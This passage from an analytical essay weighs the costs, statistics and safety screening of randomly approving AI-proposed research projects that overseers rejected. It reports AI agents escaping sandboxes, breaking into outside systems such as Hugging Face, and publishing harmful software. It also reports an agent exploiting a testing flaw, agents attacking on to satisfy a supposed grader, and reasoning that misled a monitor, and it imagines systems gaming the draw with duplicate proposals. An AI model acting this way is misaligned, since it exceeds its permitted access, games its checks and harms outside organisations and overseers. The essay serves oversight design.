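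Grouping tasks by length removes only part of this problem, since two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. The success rate can also understate the agents' improvement, because researchers may hand over harder tasks as they come to trust their agents.

A laboratory could find out by giving agents a random sample of tasks researchers had planned to do themselves. This is random approval on a small scale, and a wasted three-hour task is a much smaller loss than a wasted project.

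OpenAI's September figures also lack outcomes for some delegated tasks. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain. Uncertain outcomes are probably more common in open-ended research than in fixing a broken program, so the published rates may be least informative about the tasks most like proposed research projects.

The 46% figure also doesn't show whether an AI system can choose good projects, because finishing a task is different from choosing one. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers still criticized the agents' research judgment in interviews. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

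### Two sets of research sessions

Anthropic's comparison of next steps, described earlier, comes closer to measuring judgment. The best model won 64% of the time on the 129 detours, but models won only about 20% of the time on the 127 moments when the researcher's move was strong. With samples of this size, the gap is too large to be due to chance.

Anthropic ran the second set to check whether the judge, itself a Claude model, was biased. A judge that preferred Claude's suggestions would have favored them there too, so the low figure is reassuring. But the overall result could be almost anything between 20% and 64%, depending on the mix of the two kinds of moment. If researchers took detours in a fifth of all moments, the models would win about 29% of the time. They would win half the time only if detours made up 68% of the total. Anthropic doesn't say how common detours are.

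Even a model with the same judgment as the researchers would score much higher on moments when the researcher chose badly than on moments when the researcher chose well. Suppose the model and the researcher each pick a good step half the time, independently, and the judge picks at random when both steps are equally good. When the researcher chose badly, the model wins 75% of the time, because it picks a good step in half the cases and wins half of the ties in the rest. When the researcher chose well, the model ties in half the cases and loses the rest, so it wins 25% of the time. Across all moments it wins 50%, which correctly reflects their equal judgment. A score of 64% on the researchers' detours is therefore no evidence that the model has better judgment than they do.

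The 129 moments are more useful for comparing models. The best model in November 2025 won 51% of them, and the best in April 2026 won 64%. Both results come from the same moments, so the choice of cases can't alone explain the improvement.

A laboratory can easily make the same mistake with proposals. Someone who wants to show that overseers are too strict will remember rejected ideas that later worked for a rival group, while an overseer who wants to defend the rejections will remember the ones that failed. Either set of examples could be accurate and still give a misleading error rate.

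### The price of a draw

The April study of automated alignment researchers cost about $18,000, which is the best-documented price for an AI-run research project. Its agents tried many methods on one problem, so a single proposal might cost much less. At $18,000 each, 40 randomly approved projects would cost $720,000 a quarter, or almost $2.9 million a year.

The overseers reject four times as many proposals as they approve, so randomly approving 5% of the rejected ones adds 40 projects to the 200 already approved. Those 40 make up 17% of the 240 projects the laboratory runs, and this share grows as the overseers become stricter.

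| Approved out of 1,000 | Rejected | Drawn at 5% | Cost of the draw | Share of all projects run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 25 | $450,000 | 5% |
| 200 | 800 | 40 | $720,000 | 17% |
| 100 | 900 | 45 | $810,000 | 31% |
| 20 | 980 | 49 | $882,000 | 71% |

The bill less than doubles from the first row to the last, but in the last row the laboratory runs more rejected projects than approved ones. Low acceptance rates do occur. For example, the automated system in *AutoResearch* ran about 22 of 355 ideas, and randomly approving 5% of the rest would have added about 17 more.

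The bill also grows with the number of proposals, which cost very little to generate. If the AI system made 10,000 proposals a quarter and the overseers still approved 200, a 5% draw from the rejections would mean running 490 projects for $8.8 million. The laboratory doesn't need that many, because the precision of the estimated success rate depends mainly on how many projects it runs. Drawing 40 from 9,800 rejections is about as informative as drawing 40 from 800. Budgeting for a number of projects therefore makes more sense than budgeting for a percentage, although a small draw from a large pool is less likely to include any particular kind of proposal.

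$720,000 is not a lot compared with what a leading company already spends. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers who use agents as OpenAI's did in October. The top ten use at least $23,000 a day each and the next forty at least $2,400 each, which comes to at least $326,000 a day, or nearly $20 million over 60 working days. The draw would add less than 4% to that. For a university group, $720,000 could be more than its entire budget.

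### Larger experiments and human time

The price depends most on the scale of the experiments. The table compares three sizes of project, assuming a researcher's time costs $200 an hour. The hours staff spend supervising the agents and grading the results are guesses.

| Size of project | Compute per project | Staff hours per project | Compute for 40 | Staff time for 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $500 | 4 | $20,000 | $32,000 |
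| Medium | $18,000 | 10 | $720,000 | $80,000 |
| Large | $500,000 | 40 | $20 million | $320,000 |

For small experiments, people cost more than computing. A laboratory that works mainly on small models could afford hundreds of random approvals a quarter if it had enough people to grade them. For large training runs, compute is the main expense, and few laboratories would spend $20 million a quarter on projects they expect to fail.

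The guesses about staff time could be too low. OpenAI found that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention, and an $18,000 project involves many such tasks. If people had to carry out the projects, as in the study by Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 40 projects at 103 hours each would take 4,120 hours and cost $824,000 at $200 an hour, which is more than the agents would cost.

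Extra money may not solve a shortage of reviewers. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as its models write more code. If experienced staff's time already limits how much research a laboratory can finish, each hour they spend on a randomly approved project delays other work.

The agents also need monitoring. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the model use it covers, though this varies a lot between workloads. If the whole $18,000 went on running models, monitoring would add $3,600 to each project and $144,000 to the draw. The true figures would be lower because part of the money pays for experiments.

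### Spending and opportunity cost

Suppose the laboratory has a fixed budget of $3.6 million, enough for 200 projects. If it uses 40 of those places for random approvals, it spends nothing extra but gives up the 4 expected successes calculated earlier.

If the laboratory instead finds another $720,000 for the draw, it gains 6 successes, but it could have spent that money on the next 40 proposals that its overseers would have approved. If 25% of those succeeded, it would have gained 10, so the draw again leaves it with 4 fewer successes. At that rate each success costs $72,000, so the loss is worth $288,000, or 40% of the money spent on the draw.

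This calculation assumes that useful work is waiting for the compute. That seems likely, given Anthropic's surplus of ideas, and a week of OpenAI's records suggests that a company can quickly find other work to run. On August 7, after preliminary evidence that the Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI restricted it to more secure computing environments. In the following week, the number of GPUs (the chips used for AI training) allocated to Astra-class work fell by 59.2%, having already fallen after agents compromised the company's research infrastructure in July. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the August decline.

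These percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the compute in the workloads that OpenAI analyzed, and that total use fell by only about 2%. So a randomly approved project would normally displace other work, even in a week when a laboratory has just stopped a large part of its work. However, the figures cover only one week and one type of training, and they measure how many chips were busy but not the quality of the replacement work. If researchers filled the gap with projects they would otherwise have skipped, random approvals could have used the same chips and displaced very little of value.

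Random approvals could deliberately use spare capacity like this, but a project that runs only when chips are idle may not get a fair test.

Researchers may resist giving up compute even when the expected loss is small. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to keep the best coding agents. Taken literally, this makes the two losses about equally bad. At that ratio, a random draw that took 20% of a fixed compute budget would feel like losing about a quarter of the team. The answers were hypothetical and the ratio may not hold for smaller amounts, but a laboratory that wants its staff to give randomly approved projects a fair try should probably give those projects a separate budget.

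Outsiders see little of these trade-offs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how laboratories allocate compute, how much AI research AI performs, and how well people oversee it. A laboratory that used random approval could report compute for the randomly approved projects separately, so readers could check whether those projects got the same resources as those approved through normal review.

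### Cheaper draws

The simplest way to save money is to draw fewer projects. Drawing 20 instead of 40 cuts the cost to $360,000 but raises the typical error in the estimate of 120 missed successes from 44 to 63. The label still means the same thing, so a more complicated way of saving money needs to do better than this to be worth using.

A laboratory can lower the bill by drawing expensive proposals less often. Suppose 700 of the 800 rejected proposals would cost $10,000 each and the other 100 would cost $74,000 each, for an average of $18,000. A uniform 5% draw would include 35 of the first group and 5 of the second, and those 5 would account for more than half of the bill. If the laboratory drew only 2 of the expensive proposals and counted each as 50, the bill would fall from $720,000 to $498,000. With a 15% success rate in both groups, the typical error in the estimated number of successes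 would rise from 44 to about 48. Spending the same $498,000 on a smaller uniform draw would give an error of about 53.

Two expensive projects provide almost no information about expensive projects as a group, which matters if that group contains most of the ideas with large potential benefits. Excluding every proposal above some price would save more money, but it would have the same statistical effect as excluding hazardous proposals.

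If the laboratory caps spending, a project counts as a success only if it succeeds within the cap. Say the laboratory stops every drawn project at $9,000, and 2 of the 6 successes would have needed more than that. It then records 4 successes in 40 and estimates 80 missed successes instead of 120. This is a correct estimate of how many rejected proposals would succeed for $9,000 or less, which is the number the laboratory needs if it plans to let its AI system start projects of up to $9,000 without asking. But it can't compare this 10% rate with the 40% for approved projects unless it also checks how many of those succeeded before spending more than $9,000.

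Early stopping is riskier because somebody has to judge which projects look hopeless. Suppose the team reviews all 40 projects after spending $6,000 on each, continues 12 and stops 28. The total cost falls to $384,000. If one of the 28 would have succeeded, the laboratory records 5 successes instead of 6 and estimates 100 missed successes. It could not detect the error. The people who stop projects may share the overseers' prejudices, and early stopping would then hide the mistakes that the draw is supposed to find.

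The laboratory can avoid this bias by continuing a random quarter of the apparently hopeless projects and counting each success among them four times. In the example, it would run 7 of the 28 to the end, for a total cost of $468,000. The estimate's typical error would be about 56, and 26 full projects would give almost the same precision for the same money. The method is more attractive when the first look is cheap. If the team could sort the projects equally well after spending $2,000 on each, the total would fall to $384,000. Spending about that much on 21 full projects would give an error of around 61, compared with 56 for this method.

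Smaller runs save the most money per project, but they test a different claim. A training method that works on a small model may do nothing for a large one, as may have happened with the $18,000 project. An idea can also fail on a small model but work on a large one, in which case a small run would make a mistaken rejection look correct.

A laboratory could correct for this by running some projects at both scales. For $720,000, it could run 200 proposals at a tenth of the usual cost, rerun 20 of them, chosen at random, at full scale, and use those 20 to correct the estimate from all 200, as it would correct forecasts. If the small and full runs agree 90% of the time, with errors equally common in both directions, the estimated success rate will typically be off by about 7 percentage points. Spending the same money on 40 full projects would give a typical error of 5.5 points. If the runs agree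 97% of the time, using both scales is better, with a typical error of about 4.3 points.

Even 90% agreement isn't enough when only 15% of the proposals succeed. A laboratory can measure the agreement on approved projects before it relies on small runs, but rejected proposals may scale differently.

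## Incident reports and safety rules: which proposals should never be approved by chance

Even a cheap project on a small model can do serious damage if it reaches the wrong computers or produces knowledge that somebody could misuse. A laboratory therefore needs a written rule, fixed before the draw, for deciding which rejected proposals to leave out. In the earlier example, the rule excluded 160 of the 800 rejected proposals, and the laboratory drew its 40 projects from the other 640.

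### Unpromising or dangerous

Overseers may reject a proposal because they doubt the idea, because they fear the consequences, or both. Random approval is a good way to test their doubts but a poor way to test their fears, because a project with a 1-in-50 chance of causing an accident will usually end without one, even if the overseers were right to worry.

If the database records only "rejected", the laboratory can't tell which proposals to leave out of the random approvals. It needs to record whether the overseers would run each proposal if it were safe, and whether the proposal is safe enough to approve by chance. A proposal that is both weak and dangerous is still left out.

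The separate answers also improve guesses about how many of the excluded proposals would succeed, which the draw can't measure. Suppose overseers would have approved 60 of the 160 if they had been safe. If those 60 would succeed as often as approved proposals (40%) and the other 100 as often as those eligible for the draw (15%), about 39 of the 160 would succeed. These rates are still assumed, but they are more plausible than a single rate for all 160.

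Overseers have to decide whether each proposal is worth the compute and whether it is safe before the draw. Otherwise, someone who thinks a drawn project is a waste of compute could cancel it by calling it dangerous, and the remaining projects would no longer be a random sample.

### Harm from the way a project is run

A screen that looks only at a proposal's subject will miss some of the danger. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test was a standard exercise in which the model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed.

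A reviewer would probably have found nothing alarming in a proposal for these tests, because it would have described a sealed simulation. The models never abandoned their assigned task. Anthropic blames their part in the incidents on recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents.

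In July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environments, compromised part of the company's research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were running with reduced safeguards and that the company's monitoring of their written reasoning didn't cover these tests. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, so the same test can be far more dangerous under some conditions than others.

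All of these were cybersecurity tests, so a rule against that subject would have excluded them from random approval. But OpenAI traces some of the behavior to earlier training runs. In May, an agent that was supposed to work alone left a note in a shared software service asking other agents for a missing file. Another agent, whose task was to recreate a software package, exploited a flaw in the testing system to copy the original. A rule based on subject would have allowed that task.

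OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the main test, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked. Rejected proposals are mostly ideas that overseers expect to fail, so approving them at random will give agents many projects that can't succeed however hard they try.

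The laboratory should therefore let agents stop and report that a project can't be done, and record this as an ordinary failure. OpenAI is making more use of graders that reward agents for stopping safely. If stopping is too easy, though, agents will give up on difficult projects that would have worked, so the same rule has to apply to projects that overseers approved.

An incident can also interrupt everyone else's research. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet, then decided one workload at a time what could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains models through rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning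 run was still on hold in late August.

If an incident stopped all work in the example laboratory for two weeks of a 13-week quarter, the laboratory would lose about 12 successes, three times as many as it loses by running the draw. It would also have to postpone the remaining drawn projects, because cancelling them would leave results missing mainly for the kinds of project that take longest to clear.

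A laboratory may not notice an incident for months. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January, but the company found it only in August, because an earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a set of tests with internet access. A few quarters without a recorded incident are therefore weak grounds for relaxing an exclusion rule.

An experiment's settings can be dangerous even when nobody has misconfigured them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts the company's own incidents with one at the UK AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorized actions online. The screen should therefore cover which model will do the work, what it can reach, which safeguards are off and who can stop it. Someone then has to confirm that the actual settings match the ones that were screened.

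### Grounds for exclusion

The case for excluding a project from random approval is clearest when it would affect people or systems outside the laboratory, or do something the laboratory can't undo. Outsiders haven't agreed to take part in a lottery. A useful test is whether the laboratory could reverse every effect by shutting down its machines and deleting files. A project that emails strangers or publishes software fails this test. Read literally, the test also excludes projects that download a public dataset, but staff can usually save a copy in advance. Publishing the findings is irreversible too, but the laboratory can decide whether to do so after seeing them.

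Changes to monitoring, access or grading are dangerous because a mistake can prevent its own detection. If a project weakens the software that detects misbehavior, the laboratory may not see the damage. If it changes how projects are graded, it can corrupt the outcome labels of every other project, including the others in the draw. Research on monitoring is still valuable, and an AI system may notice weaknesses that people have missed. The laboratory can keep most of that value by excluding changes to live systems and letting agents experiment on a separate copy.

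Dual-use research produces knowledge that can do both good and harm. Examples include work that could make a pathogen more transmissible or that finds new ways to break into widely used software. A success can be more dangerous than a failure, because nobody can make people forget a result, and the overseers may have rejected the proposal for that reason. But biology and cybersecurity also include a great deal of harmless and defensive work, such as predicting which proteins bind to each other or finding flaws in the laboratory's own code. A rule that excludes only proposals whose intended result would itself help someone cause serious harm therefore blocks much less research than a rule that excludes both subjects entirely.

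Laboratories' safety policies also set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A lottery is a bad way to cross one, because the company may have to restrict the model and redirect staff at short notice. But nobody can reliably predict which project will cross one. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model, a conclusion it had reached the night before from a few days of test results.

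A workable rule would exclude any proposal to train a new frontier model or to make the strongest existing model more capable, and allow experiments on small models. Excluding those proposals would lose little, since few laboratories would fund a frontier training run by lottery anyway. A method that works on a small model may later make a large one more dangerous, but people would still have to decide to apply it to the large model.

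The hardest category is training models to behave harmfully. Safety researchers do this, for example, by teaching a small model to deceive so they can test ways of detecting deception. Excluding all such work would remove much of the alignment research that a draw might rescue. A weak model with no tools that staff delete afterwards can do little harm, but the same training applied to a model as capable as Mythos 5 could be disastrous if the model escaped. The limit should therefore depend on how capable the model is and what it can access, rather than on whether the research involves bad behavior.

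### What approval existing rules require

US rules already forbid some pathogen research projects outright and require several reviews for others. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on July 20, 2026, replaced a 2024 policy on dual-use research. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This means work that could have serious consequences for society and that aims for, or has a substantial risk of achieving, any of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more transmissible or helping it resist treatment.

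Work that might lead to one of those outcomes can receive funding only after review. The lead researcher must state in writing whether the proposal falls into either category. If it might, a panel of at least five qualified people at the institution helps analyze its risks and benefits. If the funding agency is seriously considering the proposal, a single national review body then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, and the agency decides.

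Federally funded researchers can't replace any of these steps with a lottery. A project chosen by lottery could also spend a quarter waiting for the national review body, which agencies had 90 days to establish. They had 120 days to publish guidance. In July, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from NIH, the main US funder of medical research, kept work already flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until NIH set its own requirements.

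These rules leave a large gap for AI laboratories. The policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even to design new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. The full requirements apply once a proposal includes plans to make such an agent. Guidance for research funders from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also has no finished procedure for work done entirely on computers. Most of what an AI system proposes would be computational, so a laboratory that excluded only what the law forbids could still approve dangerous biological designs by chance.

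AI companies' policies mostly cover models, not individual research proposals. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "Critical" threshold needs safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it. A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on September 1 that Astra had become the first model designated "Critical" for cybersecurity.

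Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires regular reports on the risks from its models, including any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The chief executive and a designated safety official approve each report and decide whether the company's plans can go ahead. The board and an independent trust must also approve if the case for proceeding depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

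A half-hour experiment on a small model would probably never reach any of these officials, so the policies can't supply a complete exclusion list. But the laboratory should exclude any project that needs a named person's approval from the lottery. The official might refuse, which would make the recorded approval probability wrong, or might feel pressure to agree because the lottery had already picked the project.

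Company policies can also change. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The current version separates the company's own plans from recommendations that it won't commit to following alone. The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, considers such frameworks useful but not standardized, and vulnerable to competitive pressure. If a laboratory defined its exclusions only by its safety policy, a change in that policy could therefore unintentionally change what the draw measures.

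### The chance of missing a hazard

No screen catches everything. Suppose that 0.5% of eligible proposals, or about 3 of the 640, are hazards that the screen missed. The chance that a draw of 40 includes at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{40} \approx 18\%$$

Over four quarters and 160 draws, it rises to about 55%.

If 0.5% of the 200 ordinarily approved projects were also missed hazards, ordinary approvals would pose the greater risk. The chance of at least one missed hazard among them would be 63% a quarter, and the 40 random approvals would add only a fifth more projects. But 0.5% could easily be too low for rejected proposals, because overseers presumably study a proposal more closely before funding it than before rejecting it. They may reject a weak idea after one page without noticing a danger on the third.

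To reduce the chance to 1% a quarter, the screen could miss no more than about 1 hazard in every 4,000 eligible proposals. A laboratory would find this very hard to show. Experts would have to closely examine about 12,000 eligible proposals, and find no missed hazards, to be 95% confident that the screen is this good. At 640 a quarter, that is almost five years' supply.

A second check helps more, because the laboratory can examine the 40 drawn proposals far more carefully than it could examine all 640. If this check catches four-fifths of the remaining hazardous proposals, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead falls from 18% to about 4%.

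Checkers can remove projects after the draw without biasing the estimate if they apply the original written rule, don't know what the overseers thought of the idea, and would have reached the same decision about any proposal that was drawn. Suppose they stop 2 of the 40. Each project represents 16 proposals, so about 32 more of the 640 belong in the excluded class, and the remaining 38 projects represent the other 608, approximately.

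Stopping a project partway through makes the results harder to interpret, because the danger may have appeared only because the idea was working. The project still has to stop, since safety comes first. Under the US pathogen policy, researchers whose work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research have to stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If a laboratory halts 2 of its 40 projects and 6 others succeed, it should report the sample's success rate as a range from 15%, if both halted projects would have failed, to 20%, if both would have succeeded.

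The chance of disaster is lower than the 18% chance of running a missed hazard, because most hazards would do limited damage or none. Whether the risk is acceptable depends on the average loss. In the earlier calculations, a mistaken decision to give the system autonomy lost 40 successes, worth about $2.9 million at $72,000 each, and the draw lost $288,000. With an average of 0.2 missed hazards a quarter, even a draw that was certain to prevent the mistake would be worthwhile only if the average missed hazard did less than about $13 million of damage.

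Rare disasters can dominate that average. If one missed hazard in 10,000 led to a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the average would be $100 million and the draw would not be worthwhile. At one in 100,000, the average would be $10 million and the draw would be barely worthwhile. Nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of ten, and for some harms, such as a pandemic, even $1 trillion may be too low. A small probability isn't enough to make a loss acceptable when the loss has no credible upper limit.

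Taken too far, this argument would rule out almost all research, because someone can imagine nearly any project leading to disaster. The US pathogen policy avoids this by covering only outcomes that experts would expect with "a non-trivial likelihood", not those that are technically possible but highly unlikely. A laboratory could similarly exclude a proposal from random approval when a knowledgeable person can describe a plausible way for the project to cause a loss that nobody could limit.

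Overseers sometimes accept such a risk deliberately because a project could save many lives. A random approval rarely has that justification, because the overseers have usually already judged the idea weak, and one more result improves the estimate only slightly.

### How an AI system may respond to the draw

If developers reward an AI system when its proposals go ahead, training will favor whatever gets proposals into the draw, even if the system has no long-term plan. In OpenAI's July incident, many agents already had the answer they had been asked for, but they kept attacking outside systems because they had read that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's actual grader didn't check this. A system could likewise adapt its proposals to what it believes about a lottery, and keeping the lottery secret would help only until the system came across a description of it.

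The simplest response is to submit more proposals. Applications for the British Academy's grants rose by about 70% after it introduced a lottery, and an AI system can write proposals much faster than people can. Suppose a laboratory draws 40 projects from two systems that have 400 rejected proposals each. Each system would get about 20 places. If one submitted ten times as many proposals and the overseers rejected those too, it would get about 36.

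A cap on submissions prevents this and saves reviewers' time, but it may lead a system to leave out its more unusual ideas, which are among those that reviewers might reject and random approval might then approve. Reserving 20 places for each system is less likely to have this effect, because extra submissions then compete only with the same system's other proposals.

Even when the number of places is fixed, a system can raise an idea's chance of random approval by submitting many versions of it. If it added 50 versions of one project to a pool of 799 other rejected proposals, a draw of 40 would include at least one version more than 90% of the time. Merging the versions into one entry reduces the chance to 5%. However, software that compares wording will miss a thorough rewrite, and a program that merges more readily may combine ideas that differ in one crucial step. A person could review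 the largest merged groups, where a mistake would change the draw most.

Wording is harder to deal with than numbers. When Anthropic tested a new monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor missed it because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated and no real harm was occurring. A hazard screen that reads the proposer's own account of the risks could fail the same way, even if the account is not deliberately misleading.

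The screen should therefore rely as little as possible on that account. The proposing system could fill in a form listing the data, tools and network connections the project needs, and the laboratory could block access to everything else. A project that needed something not on the form would then usually fail instead of causing harm. Blocking access doesn't stop a project from producing dangerous knowledge, so somebody also has to judge what a successful result would allow people to do.

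That judgment should come from people, or from a model unrelated to the proposer, since systems with the same training may overlook the same dangers. The screeners shouldn't benefit from the system's success. The U.S. government requires members of its review bodies to have no conflicts of interest. It also lets the national body randomly audit up to 25% of each year's statements that a project is not dangerous.

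A laboratory could copy the audit to learn how good its screen was without running anything dangerous. Rereading a random quarter of its 640 eligible proposals would take 80 hours at half an hour each. If the screen had missed hazards in 3 of the 640, the audit would have about a 58% chance of including at least one of them.

### Broad and narrow exclusions

A broader rule keeps more hazards out of the draw but leaves more proposals unmeasured. The table assumes that 20 of the 800 rejected proposals would cause serious harm and that each rule catches the number shown. The last column is the gap between the system's best-case and worst-case overall success rates, before accounting for sampling error.

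| Rule | Excluded | Real hazards caught | Chance that 40 draws include a missed hazard | Gap in the overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 40 | 14 | 28% | 4 points |
| Medium | 160 | 17 | 18% | 16 points |
| Broad | 320 | 19 | 8% | 32 points |

Supporters of a broad rule can argue that excluding many proposals only limits what the laboratory learns, whereas missing a hazard can hurt people. A broad rule also allows for screeners' mistakes. In this example, though, it excludes 301 harmless proposals to catch 19 dangerous ones. If ambitious ideas tend to look dangerous, the laboratory would learn least about the proposals where its overseers' mistakes lose the most value.

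Drawing fewer projects also reduces the risk. With the narrow rule and 20 draws, the chance of including a missed hazard is about 15%, slightly lower than with the medium rule and 40 draws. Fewer draws make the estimate noisier. The laboratory can reduce that noise by combining quarters, but combining them doesn't close the gap left by exclusions.

Broad rules also tend to be vague. The US pathogen policy moved from a list of covered agents and experiments to a general assessment of risk. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists who support tighter regulation fear its wording could make the rules harder to understand. A list is clearer but misses dangers that nobody has thought of. A laboratory could use a short list plus a general clause for anything else that worries the screener, and record which one excluded each proposal.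 If the general clause accounted for more exclusions each quarter, the laboratory would know that its record was covering less and less of the system's work.

The laboratory can run a borderline proposal in a contained form instead of excluding it or running it as written. Agents would work without internet access, on a small model and with a time limit, and the project would move to a larger run only after someone has checked the results. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a similar progression for models, from isolated research environments to closely monitored use inside the company and then release. A 2026 report in 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, adds that training stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

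If containment fails once in 20 times, the chance that a missed hazard gets out during 40 draws falls from 18% to about 1%. That calculation assumes containment is no more likely to fail for a dangerous project than for a harmless one, but the July incident suggests it is. Although OpenAI had tested the isolated environment beforehand, its agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. The most capable models are the most likely both to do serious harm and to escape.

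Containment therefore makes harm less likely without limiting how bad it could be. It suits a project that would cause expensive but recoverable damage if it got out, such as damage to the laboratory's own files, but not one whose results could help someone start an epidemic. Similarly, under the US pathogen policy, a researcher's safety plan has to remove the prohibited work from the experiment, and can't just propose doing it more carefully.

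Contained runs also need someone with the authority to end them. After July, OpenAI set clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. For a randomly approved project, someone outside the project team should make that decision, and that person should have no stake in whether the overseers were right to reject it.
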